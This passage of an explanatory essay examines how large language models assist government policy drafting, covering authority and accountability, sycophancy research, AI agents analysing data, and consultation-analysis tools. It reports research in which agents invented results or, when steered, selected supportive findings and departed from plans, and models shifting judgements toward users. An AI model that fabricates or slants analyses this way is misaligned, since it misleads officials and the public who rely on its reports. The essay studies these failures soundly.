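# Using large language models to draft government policy: advising officials and deciding for them

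## How government policy is made, and what it means to decide it

Government policy is what a government sets out to do about a public matter, and the laws, regulations and spending it uses to do it. Officials draft most of it long before anyone signs or votes on it, and some now use large language models for part of that drafting. A large language model (from here on, a model) is a system trained on large amounts of text that answers a written request by generating text piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples.

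Jordan Ascher, in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), lists several American cases. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using a model to rescind half of all federal regulations. The Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to have Google's Gemini write proposed rules. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, and other agencies are building tools to sort public comments.

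A language model has an advisory role when it supplies material to an official who makes the choice and could reject what the model wrote. The decision is delegated to the model when its output settles the matter, either because a rule makes it binding or because in practice nobody examines it. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how policy is made, since a policy decision is rarely a single event.

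### From a problem to a policy

Suppose 400 pedestrians die on a country's roads every year, and the transport minister has decided that the number should fall to 300 within five years. Her department spends £10m a year on pedestrian safety.

The minister set that priority herself. She chose pedestrians over cyclists or late trains, and she picked a number and a date. Ministers normally make these choices themselves, influenced by party manifestos, the finance ministry and the newspapers. The department's analysts (statisticians, economists, researchers) then work out where and why pedestrians die and what has reduced deaths elsewhere. Policy officials, the civil servants who run the project from day to day, consult by publishing a proposal or a set of questions and meeting councils, police forces, motoring groups and bereaved families. In the United States, a version of this consultation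 is usually compulsory in rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency makes binding regulations. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and has to respond to the significant ones.

Policy officials also draw up the option set, the list of courses of action put to the minister. Analysts estimate what each option would cost and how many lives it might save, and a senior policy official recommends one in a written submission. Once the minister has chosen, legislative lawyers turn her choice into the text of a regulation or a bill. The official or minister responsible for the document then formally approves it, a step called sign-off. A bill must then pass through parliament.

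In practice, departments don't follow these steps in order. A lawyer may find that an option needs a new legal power, which changes the set of options, or someone consulted may raise an objection that sends the analysts back to their data. Partly for this reason, some scholars prefer to describe policymaking by function. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, treat it as information processing with four functions: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting policies.

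Deciding is not among the four, but Fourie and colleagues assume that no part of the processing is neutral, and the pedestrian case supports them. The minister's target doesn't specify which hundred deaths to prevent. An analyst may steer money towards busy urban main roads by counting deaths per road, or towards villages without pavements by counting deaths per kilometre walked. An official who leaves out lower speed limits because motorists hated them last time has ruled out an option the minister never got to consider. The lawyer who defines "residential street" determines where the rule applies. All of them make policy through work that sounds technical, mostly in small choices but sometimes in large ones.

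### How a model produces text

According to Fourie and colleagues, a model splits the request into tokens, which are mostly fragments of words or symbols. It converts the tokens into lists of numbers, processes them all together and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the response is complete. The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, the model predicts next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. Developers then train it further on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and finally adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements.

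Suppose the text so far runs "The best way to cut pedestrian deaths is to". The word "lower", as in speed limits, might get a high score and "build", as in crossings, a slightly lower one. A function called the softmax turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model can often change. If "lower" scores one point more than "build" and they are the only two candidates, the model chooses "lower" 73% of the time at $T=1$ and 88% of the time at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the model should always choose the top-scoring token, but *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) cautions that this is true only "theoretically". One word can matter a good deal because the model chooses each later word based on the text so far, so a paragraph that starts with "build"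 will go on to be about crossings.

Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true, so plausible text can be false. Fourie and colleagues compare a model to a calculator, except that it returns a plausible continuation of a text rather than the correct number. An official who asks for the general arguments about speed limits, which many people have written about, will probably get a good answer. If she asks how many people died at one particular junction in 2019, she may get a number in the same confident tone, whether or not anyone has given the model the record. Ascher similarly argues that models do well on widely discussed ideas and poorly on specific facts, unless someone supplies the relevant documents. The same fault produces fabricated references, which look like evidence but cite sources that do not exist or do not say what the model's text claims.

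The random draw also means that the same question can get different answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports tests in which two small models were repeatedly given identical prompts. Even at temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. Altering the prompts raised those figures to 57% and 27%, and at a temperature of 0.7 almost every run produced a new text. Both are older models, and a different text need not contain a different conclusion. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes sending one reasoning problem twice to a larger model, DeepSeek R1, which reached the same correct answer by two differently worded derivations. But an exam problem has one right answer, while a question like "What should we do about pedestrian deaths?" has many defensible ones, so the draw has more room to change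 the substance. An official who runs the question once sees only one of the possible answers, which is why Ascher suggests asking several times and looking at how much the answers vary.

A model also tends to agree with the views its user shows or implies, which researchers call sycophancy. They disagree about exactly what counts, and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts towards the user's, and social sycophancy, where only its praise and tone do. The substantive kind matters more for policy, and it can be hard to spot. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists forms of sycophancy that include leaving out an uncomfortable caveat and dropping a sound position because the user pushed back without a new argument. The usual explanation is the last stage of training, when developers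 tune a model to earn people's approval. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that agreeing often scores better than disagreeing at this stage, and the model keeps doing it after training.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how users' opinions and political identities affect models' replies to policy questions. They gave 13 models short, neutral news items about 450 American policy dilemmas and asked for an opinion on each. Adding a first-person opinion from the user raised the share of replies that presented one side's facts or arguments while omitting the other's from 9% to 28%. Describing the user's political group, without stating an opinion, raised it to 20%. The models varied widely, and one of them, Kimi-K2.5, moved against the opinions users stated. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the test material, and the replies were graded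 by a panel of three models, two of which were among the 13 tested. In a check of 100 replies, the panel's stance scores agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.63). The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, though the increase itself is harder to dismiss.

It is unclear whether sycophancy changes what people decide. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, from investing to supporting public policies, and recorded which way each person was leaning before a chat with a model. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported that leaning. Yet the chats on average pulled people away from their leanings, narrowing the gap between people who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse.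 The chats probably had this effect because even a flattering model mentions things its user hadn't thought of. Making the model more sycophantic reduced the effect, but people still ended up no more polarised than those who had no chat.

That is good news for an official who talks a problem through with a model and then makes up her own mind, but less clearly so for her minister. The minister reads the submission that came out of the conversation, and cannot tell from it whether a prompt such as "make the case for lower speed limits" led the model to give fewer counter-arguments.

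### Formal and effective authority

The minister's position would be much the same without a model. Suppose a civil servant sends her a twelve-page submission that sets out three options, recommends lower speed limits on residential streets and encloses a letter to local councils for her signature. She opens it at nine in the evening with a dozen other documents waiting, reads two pages, finds them sensible and signs. She doesn't know that the civil servant also looked at raised crossings on main roads and dropped them because they would take too long to build. The law gives the decision to her alone, so she could have sent the paper back. Neither of them broke a rule, but the civil servant controlled which options she saw and largely determined which one she took.

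In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority from effective authority, which they call "real". Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, while effective authority is actual control over what is decided. They remark that a country's president controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

In their model a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects whose merits neither knows at first. By putting in effort, the superior learns the merits with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$. A superior who knows the merits picks her favourite project, worth $B$ to her. If only the subordinate knows them, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average; $\alpha$ runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how well his aims fit hers. She accepts, because a project she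 picked blindly could be far worse. Her expected payoff is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $g_P(E)$ is the cost of finding out for herself. The middle term is the rubber stamp, and it applies with probability $(1-E)e$. To put invented numbers on it: if the minister gets to the bottom of one submission in ten, and her officials know their subject nine times in ten, then their preference carries the day 81% of the time.

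$E$ falls as the subordinate becomes better informed and his aims get closer to the superior's, because she then gains less from checking him. Even a superior who is not lazy therefore loses control when she has good staff. Overload and urgency also lower $E$. A signature on an unaltered draft proves little, since a minister who has studied the matter and agrees with the draft keeps both kinds of authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that the count needs correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to lose.

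In the pedestrian case, too, different people had authority over different choices. The target of 300 was still the minister's decision in every sense, but the civil servant chose the set of options.

If the councils revolt, however, parliament will summon the minister. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only supplying information. Publishing the submission might therefore help a forum, but it would not be enough for accountability. So many people work on a policy as it passes through a department that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed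 what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Governments usually deal with this through hierarchy. The minister takes the blame in public, then demands an explanation from the civil servant, who is obliged to give her one.

If a model writes the submission, much of the same reasoning applies, and some of the problems get worse. A model can write twelve pages in about a minute, which gives each minister more to read and lowers $E$. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers it further. Ascher likens models to junior staff, whose work managers have always had to review, and concludes that agencies should limit their use of models to what humans can review.

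The comparison fails in two ways. First, Aghion and Tirole's subordinate admits when he has learned nothing, because a bad enough project would hurt him too, and this candour is a large part of why it is reasonable to approve his proposals without checking them. A language model has no such stake and can produce a fluent proposal without any knowledge to support it. Second, the chain of explanation breaks. The minister can ask a model why it left out raised crossings, but it will only generate more text, and no penalty she could impose would matter to it. Fourie and colleagues therefore want a named person to answer for every decision a model contributes to.

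### The roles a model can take

A department can give a model one or more of a civil servant's tasks without handing over the whole job. For each task, the question is which choices the model, rather than the official, has made.

| Role of the model | In the pedestrian case | A choice that may pass to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data for a priority already chosen | Find patterns in the 400 deaths | Which deaths to group together and compare |
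| Reading evidence and public comments | Summarise 5,000 consultation replies | Which objections the minister hears about |
| Proposing options | List ways to prevent 100 deaths a year | What never reaches the option set |
| Ranking options and recommending one | Put the list in order for a given budget | How much weight cost, delay and lives each get |
| Writing the text | Draft the speed-limit regulation | Which streets and vehicles the wording covers |
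| Making the decision | Set limits street by street, with no official approving each | The outcome itself |

On paper, the roles run from the most modest to the most far-reaching, but in practice the order may be reversed. Officials who know road safety well and wrote the options themselves can reject a model's recommendation in five minutes, so the model is only advising them. Now suppose nobody reads the 5,000 consultation replies, and the model's summary omits the bus companies' warning that the new limits would wreck their timetables. The model was only asked to summarise, but it has determined what the minister knows about the consultation. Whatever the law says about who may delegate such a power, this is delegation, even though nobody in the department chose it.

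## Statistical analysis for a priority already chosen

Even after a minister has set a target for reducing road deaths, analysing the data involves choices, some of which determine which roads get the money. Her analysts need to know where people die and what would prevent it. They might give this work to an agent, which is a model set up to write code, run it, read the output and continue until the task is done. This looks like the safest job to give a model, and anyone can inspect the code afterwards. Officials can't check most of what a model writes in this way.

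### What a rerun can check

The agent might start with ten years of police collision records and a survey of how far people walk. It joins the files, removes duplicates and deals with missing entries. Then it counts deaths by road, fits a regression (an equation relating deaths to factors such as traffic speed and street lighting), forecasts the effect of a new measure and writes up the results.

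A second analyst can rerun the code on the same files and check whether it produces the same numbers. This catches a serious failure, in which an agent reports numbers that its code did not produce. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes pilot runs in which some agents confidently reported results they had invented, while others repeated published findings from their training data without analysing the data they were given.

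Rerunning the code can't show whether it counted the right things. Code that leaves out pedestrians who die in hospital six weeks after a collision, or who are killed in a supermarket car park, will give the same total every time. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a survey that used the number 999,996 for people who hadn't stated their household income. Code that treats 999,996 as an income runs without an error. Someone can catch that mistake by checking the code against the survey's documentation, but no documentation will settle whether a death in a car park should count towards the minister's target.

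### Ranking the roads

Ranking roads is the clearest example of an analysis that contains a policy choice. The department can afford to rebuild one of four candidate roads this year (the figures are invented).

| Road | Deaths a year | Million km walked a year | Deaths per million km | Rank by deaths | Rank by deaths per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City high street | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ring road | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
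| Suburban street | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Village lane without a pavement | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1 |

The builders go to the high street if roads are ranked by deaths, but to the village lane if they are ranked by deaths per kilometre. Both rankings are correct, and an agent asked to "find the most dangerous roads" could reasonably return either.

The minister's target is a number of deaths, which favours the first ranking. If rebuilding halves the deaths on whichever road is chosen, it saves 0.45 lives a year on the high street and 0.05 in the village. But the villager faces ten times the risk per kilometre walked, and she may have no other way to reach the bus stop. The minister might want to spend some of the money in villages anyway, but she can only make that choice if she sees both columns.

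The time span matters too, because deaths on any one road are rare. The lane has had one death in ten years. If that is its true average and the risk is constant, the number of deaths in a decade follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the chance of seeing none is

$$P(0) = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

So in more than a third of decades the lane would have no deaths and fall to the bottom of both rankings, even though it was as dangerous as before. An analyst can make the figure more stable by pooling data from similar lanes, but she then has to judge which lanes are similar.

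Judging whether a measure worked requires a comparison group. Last year's twenty worst junctions will usually have fewer deaths this year even if nothing is done to them, because their high death counts were partly bad luck. An agent that compares the same junctions before and after new crossings were installed will attribute this drop to the crossings. If it compares those junctions with equally bad ones that got no crossings, the effect will probably look smaller.

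Other judgements assign a monetary value to lives and time. If lower speed limits on some streets would save one life and add 300,000 hours to drivers' journeys each year, the lost time is worth £3m at £10 an hour. The limits are then worth it if the department values preventing a death at £4m, but not at £2m. Analysts also discount future benefits, so a benefit $B$ arriving in $t$ years is worth $B/(1+r)^t$ today. With a discount rate $r$ of 3.5%, a life saved in twenty years counts for about half as much as one saved now, and at 1.5% it counts for about three quarters. The lower rate favours a crossing that will last for decades over extra police patrols that work only this year. If the request omits these figures, an agent will probably fill in its own, which may be sensible but which nobody in the department will have chosen.

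### One dataset, many answers

Human analysts disagree about such choices even when they are competent and honest. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 footballers and their red cards, and asked whether referees were more likely to send off dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, one that is hard to attribute to chance, and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work each explained little of the spread.

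In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the data and objected that the question had been unclear, so the teams were partly answering different questions. The objection seems right, but a government would face the same problem, because "Which roads are most dangerous?" is at least as vague as the question about referees.

Agents behave in much the same way. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents, running on two Claude models, study ten years of trading in an American stock-market fund. As with the road ranking, the choice of measure mattered greatly: whether agents counted trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance between their estimates of how it had changed. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but at most 0.25 among agents that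 had made the same choice. Each model also consistently favoured certain measures, so a department that switches models may change its results without meaning to.

When other agents reviewed the reports, the disagreement stayed almost the same. It shrank once the agents saw five highly rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. A department that asks several agents and gets one answer should therefore check that they worked separately.

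A model's analyses vary randomly, as its wording does. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, 480 times in all, to see how often departments reappointed people. The estimates varied even at temperature zero. Most of the differences arose before the regression, when the code sorted records, handled missing values and dropped rows. Most runs still found no clear statistical relationship, though a few could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. The models could not see or fix errors in their code, so agents that can may do better.

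### How the wording of a request changes the conclusion

Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the one about red cards. They framed the request in five ways, from telling the agent that the hypothesis was probably false to ordering it to find support by any means. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset. Another model audited every run and rejected about a third of them, including more than half of those in which the agent was told to hunt for support. The gap was smaller after the audit but did not disappear.

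Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect. So an official probably does little harm by mentioning that she expects lower speed limits to work, but if she asks for the analysis that best shows they work, the model may produce it.

Alizadeh and colleagues found that such a bias can enter when an agent interprets its estimates. They ran two newer agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When they told the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that endorsed it rose from 10% to 90%, yet its estimates hardly changed. It had mostly dropped the rule for deciding what would count as support. An analyst who reran that code would get the same numbers and could still reach an unsupported conclusion.

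The written report may not reveal the choices either. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) compared code with reports for about 200 of the red-card analyses that Bertran and colleagues had generated, along with some from the original human teams. Between 7% and 9% of the choices in the code were missing from the reports. The choices most closely tied to the agents' verdicts included two that a minister is unlikely to ask about: how to calculate the margin of error and what to do with players who had no skin-tone rating.

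### How accurate the agents are

Accuracy depends a good deal on the agent's task. Alizadeh and colleagues also asked their agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients. With the original code, both agents matched every coefficient that could be matched. Without it, Claude Code got the exact figures less than 1% of the time and Codex 39% at best, although both usually got the direction and significance right when given the original specification. The shortfall came mostly from choices the published paper hadn't documented, such as how to handle those 999,996s, so it is hard to attribute to the agents' statistics.

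The best current models still make mistakes when they interpret results. *NIBench* (2026) tests whether agents can use brain-imaging data to tell if a claim is supported, contradicted or undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each got 73.1% right with the data, compared with 59.3% and 40.7% without it. Opus was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times. In one run it accepted a claim because 94% of its variants of the analysis were significant, even though its own interval of plausible values included zero. The variants all used the same participants, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. An agent that tried fifty regressions on the same 400 deaths could make the same mistake.

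Tests built on policy questions are scarcer and older. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025 on American and Chinese policy. The models scored between 66% and 80% on applied questions, which included calculations, and between 42% and 62% on recalling facts such as dates. Those scores are now out of date, and an agent working from the department's own files has less need to recall facts.

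### Simulating a measure before trying it

The minister will want to know how many lives a measure would save before she pays for it. An agent can write a simulation to estimate this, with the assumptions visible in the code. For example, if 160 people a year die on the streets where the speed limit would fall, half of drivers would obey the new limit, and full obedience would prevent 40% of the deaths, the estimate is 160 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 32 lives saved a year. If 80% of drivers would obey, it is about 51. An analyst who finds either obedience rate unrealistic can change it.

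A language model can also simulate the effects of a policy itself. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) did this for policies against harms from generative AI in the media. It started with short stories about each harm, written in 2024 by GPT-4, which is now long out of date. A model rewrote the stories as if certain policies were in force, and another model, tuned to ordinary people's ratings, scored how severe and widespread the harm seemed before and after. For political manipulation, 31 possible actions gave about two billion combinations. A search algorithm looked for good combinations by weighing the harm score, cost and public support, and different weights produced very different policies.

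Barnett and colleagues say that this method measures perceived harm reduction, not actual harm reduction, and that it should support decision-makers and never replace them. Applied to roads, it would pick out measures that make a convincing story, such as a lower speed limit, even in towns where nobody would obey it. The method may help a department decide what to study next, but its scores are not a forecast of deaths and can't be used as one.

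### Writing the specification first

A department can still reasonably use agents to analyse the collision records. Analysts who write their own code face the same choices, and agents make it quick and cheap to test how much those choices matter. Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study it was modelled on took the equivalent of 27 years' work. A department can easily afford to rank its roads both ways, but it can also easily run twenty analyses and show the minister only the one she will like.

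The best protection is to write down a specification before anyone sees the results. For the pedestrian project, half a page would be enough to state which deaths count and over which years, whether to rank roads by deaths or by deaths per kilometre, which untreated roads to use for comparison, what value to put on a life, and how much weight to give the future. It should also say what result would count as evidence that a measure works, since that is the rule Claude Code dropped. The official should make these choices, taking to the minister any that move money between places or groups of people, and can leave the other choices in the analysis to the agent.

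There is some evidence that this works. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one human team's written specification from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The estimates clustered around that team's result. But only one specification was tested, and a narrow spread doesn't show that the specification was good.

A plan also needs someone to enforce it. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many analyses as its own plans implied, and human teams had run 1.8 times as many as theirs. Some departures from a plan are justified. For example, if the walking survey missed the villages, nobody can calculate deaths per kilometre there. But the official should have to approve each departure and record the reason.

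If the agent drafts the specification and the official approves it unread, the agent has made the choices. If the official chooses between two rankings after learning that one sends the money to the high street and the other sends it to the village, she is choosing who gets the money rather than how to measure danger, and she should tell the minister so.

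## Reading evidence and public comments

In the pedestrian project, the department publishes its proposal to lower speed limits on residential streets, and 5,000 people and organisations reply. Officials also have research reports, council minutes and coroners' findings to read. A model can read all of this in an afternoon and return ten themes, each with a count and a quotation. The same replies can support many different lists of themes, so rerunning the analysis is a weaker check on these counts than on the statistics they resemble.

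### From 5,000 replies to ten themes

The usual method is thematic analysis, in which a reader labels the meaningful passages in a text and groups the labels into themes. When a model does the work, software first splits the replies into batches small enough for it to process. The model labels each point it finds and merges labels that mean roughly the same thing into themes. It then rereads every reply and records which themes the reply mentions. Software counts the mentions of each theme, and the model or an official picks quotations to illustrate the themes.

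A point that few people make can be lost at almost any of these steps, but merging is the riskiest. Suppose 900 replies complain that driving to work will take longer, 40 that ambulances will arrive later, and five, all from bus companies, that the new limits will wreck their timetables. If the model merges by subject, all 945 become "longer journeys", and the quotation for that theme will probably come from a commuter. If it merges by who is affected, the bus companies get their own theme, but a rule that drops themes with fewer than 50 replies would remove it. Either way, the minister doesn't learn about the timetables, even though the model read all five replies correctly.

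Rewording the themes can also lose information. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) owns a tool called Consult for analysing consultations. According to DSIT's official description, *Consult*, the tool rewrites any theme that implies agreement or disagreement so that the final list is neutral. This stops the list from favouring one side, but "the limits will wreck bus timetables" may become "bus timetables" and be grouped with replies from people who think slower traffic will help the buses.

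People miss rare points too. Analysts working by hand normally draw up their themes from a sample, and the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives the department's recommended sample size as 100 to 200 replies. A random sample of 200 would contain none of the five letters about 82% of the time ($0.96^5 \approx 0.82$). The analysts then read every reply to assign themes, so they may still notice the point. The department's tool, which uses Google's Gemini models, searches separately for "golden insights", meaning rare points that may matter to policy. Officials then decide which to keep.

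### Who decides which themes exist

In *Governing the evidence base*, a 2026 article in *Data & Policy*, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge compared four ways of doing thematic analysis. They used 63 United Nations documents on artificial intelligence from 2017 to 2024. Leam (2026) sets out the results in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*.

Five experts analysed the documents by hand, and their analysis was the deepest. They noticed unstated relationships and assumptions, while the models missed important context. The cheapest method was a topic model, an older statistical technique that looks for words that tend to occur together. It produced 14 rough topics but no quotations that would let anyone check them against the text.

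The other two methods used GPT models. In one, the researchers gave a custom version of ChatGPT a written protocol that set out its role, steps and output format, and required a quotation for every label. It returned 713 distinct labels, or codes, from which the researchers built 12 themes. They had to check its work throughout, because it sometimes produced spurious material or followed instructions inconsistently, and very long documents exceeded its limits.

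In the other, a script sent each document to the model with fixed instructions and wrote the answers to a spreadsheet. This produced 473 codes and 57 themes, which overlapped because the model had analysed each document separately. Two further passes, one to merge themes and one to resolve overlaps, cut the 57 to nine. Turobov and Coyle set the criteria for both passes and checked the remaining themes against the codes and quotations. They conclude that "whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". People made the important judgements when they set up the script and when they merged its results, even though the script looked fully automatic.

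The study used a model from 2024. A current one could read much longer documents and would probably follow instructions more reliably. It could also merge the 57 themes without help, but a better model doesn't remove the problem, because it would be using criteria that nobody in the department had chosen. The study's 63 official documents are more alike than 5,000 letters from the public. All four methods found the same core subjects in them, such as human rights and security, but the criteria would probably matter more with more varied material.

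An official on the pedestrian project could write her criteria in a few lines. She might tell the model to keep two objections apart if they would call for different changes to the policy, never to drop a point only because few people made it, and to list the unmerged labels in an annex. The summary would then keep the bus companies' warning, but it would be longer, and somebody would have to read the annex. Turobov and Coyle also want each department's accountable officer to sign off on the method, which makes one person responsible for the choice.

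### Consult and its accuracy scores

Consult's best-known use was in the Independent Water Commission's 2025 review of water industry regulation in England and Wales. In a press release that October, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the government claimed that Consult had sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed only 22 hours to check the results. Reviewers in the government's other evaluations took a median of about 20 seconds per response. At that pace, 22 hours is enough for about 4,000 responses, so the experts can't have checked most of them individually. The government also said that Consult's results matched those of at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because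 Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

The Independent Water Commission used the tool more narrowly, according to its final summary of responses (2025). It ran the tool on written answers to its questionnaire and added answers from organised campaigns where their questions matched its own. Its policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one.

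The government's accuracy claims mostly rest on a measure called the F1 score. For each reply, precision $P$ is the share of the tool's labels that a human reviewer also chose, and recall $R$ is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. The score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a reviewer identifies cost and buses as the topics of a reply, and the tool identifies only cost, then precision is $P=1$, recall is $R=0.5$ and the F1 score is 0.67. The evaluators average this score over all replies, and an average of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

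| Test | What the reviewers did | Tool against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.76 | 0.81 (from an earlier test) |
| Consult, water review | Two groups labelled responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits consultation | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Department for Transport's tool, blind test | Labelled responses without seeing the tool's labels | 0.75 | – |
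| Department for Transport's tool, live pilots | Corrected the tool's labels | 0.93 | – |

The government's Incubator for AI, which builds Consult, ran the Scottish and benefits tests. In *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), six Scottish officials checked each response with Consult's labels already ticked and changed any labels they disagreed with. They left 60% of responses unchanged. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) of the benefits consultation, 125 people did the same with 87,738 responses. They left 73% unchanged in the main phase, and the scores were about the same for people who reported a disability and those who didn't.

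The Incubator concludes from the benefits test that Consult is at least as good as a human process, because reviewers agreed with its labels more than with each other's. But all the reviewers started from Consult's labels, which favours the tool and makes the evidence weaker than it sounds. If two people correct the same draft and each changes a different label, each differs from the draft in one place, but they differ from each other in two. People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, known as anchoring, which would favour the tool further.

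The Department for Transport used both designs to test its own tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool scored 0.93 when officials corrected its labels and 0.75 when people worked without seeing them. It found 90% of the final list of themes when officials started from its suggestions, but only 75% of the themes that people drew up independently. The two designs used different sets of responses, and the developers improved the tool along the way, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap. Still, the blind result is the better guide to whether a tool and a person would reach the same answer separately.

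A tool can also score highly and still handle new arguments badly. In the Scottish test, reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times for points that fitted none of the listed themes, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", which it had wrongly applied to people who gave a reason. In the benefits test, only reviewers could use an equivalent label, and they applied it to 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200.

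Some of those labels were mistakes or marked general hostility. But when the Scottish officials looked again, they found most of the missing themes on Consult's original, longer list, so those themes had been lost when the list was shortened. Such losses barely change an average score. If Consult missed all five letters from the bus companies, its average over 5,000 replies would fall by less than 0.001.

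All the scores in the table come from the government bodies that built or used the tools. *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis* (Wen, Clough and Paton, 2025), an academic test on different material, compared GPT-4o with human coders on data from Tearfund, a Christian charity. Their agreement was 0.61 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The Department for Transport's tool scored 0.71 on the same measure in a blind test and 0.91 when officials corrected its labels. An outside check of the water review would need the original responses. A minister told parliament in October 2025 that the Commission had to decide whether to publish them (Parallel Parliament, *Independent Water Commission*, 2025).

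On this evidence, Consult probably assigns responses to a given list of themes about as consistently as a human team does. It is much less clear that the list will include every theme it should, and this matters more as officials check fewer responses. DSIT announced in *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, though they would still review the themes.

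### Counting replies and weighing arguments

Makinson and colleagues argue that errors in labelling individual replies matter little if the ranking of themes stays the same, and they call the ranking "the key driver of policy recommendations". But in their example, the reviewers' corrections swapped the top two themes, lowering Consult's count for the first from 318 replies to 250 and raising its count for the second from 277 to 329.

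The Department for Transport puts less weight on ranking themes by how common they are. People choose whether to reply to a consultation, so counting their replies doesn't show what the public thinks, and a common theme may not matter more to the decision than a rare one. In its guidance, the department prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages.

The department seems right about this, at least for arguments. The minister knew before consulting that lower limits would annoy commuters, so she learns little from the nine-hundredth letter saying so. But she could learn from a single bus company's letter that a route would need two more buses to keep its timetable, which may be a reason to exempt that road. She has to decide whether a claim is true and what she would change if it were, and she can't settle either question by counting the people who made it.

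The number of comments can itself be evidence, as when 300 parents each describe a near miss outside a different school. Counts also give the minister some idea of how much opposition to expect, so she needs them as well as a separate list of every distinct argument. A model can draft the list, but a policy official has to work out which arguments are sound, and this takes far longer than reading a ranking.

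### When machines write the replies

Counting responses also gives more weight to anyone who can send a lot of them. Of the 50,114 responses to the water review, 48,345 came through four organised campaigns. Campaigns are legitimate, and the Independent Water Commission could see where these responses came from. The 970 sent through the campaign group WildFish all followed one template, so they were easy to recognise and analyse separately. A language model can write 970 letters that make the same point in different words, each with invented personal details, and software that looks for duplicates won't connect them.

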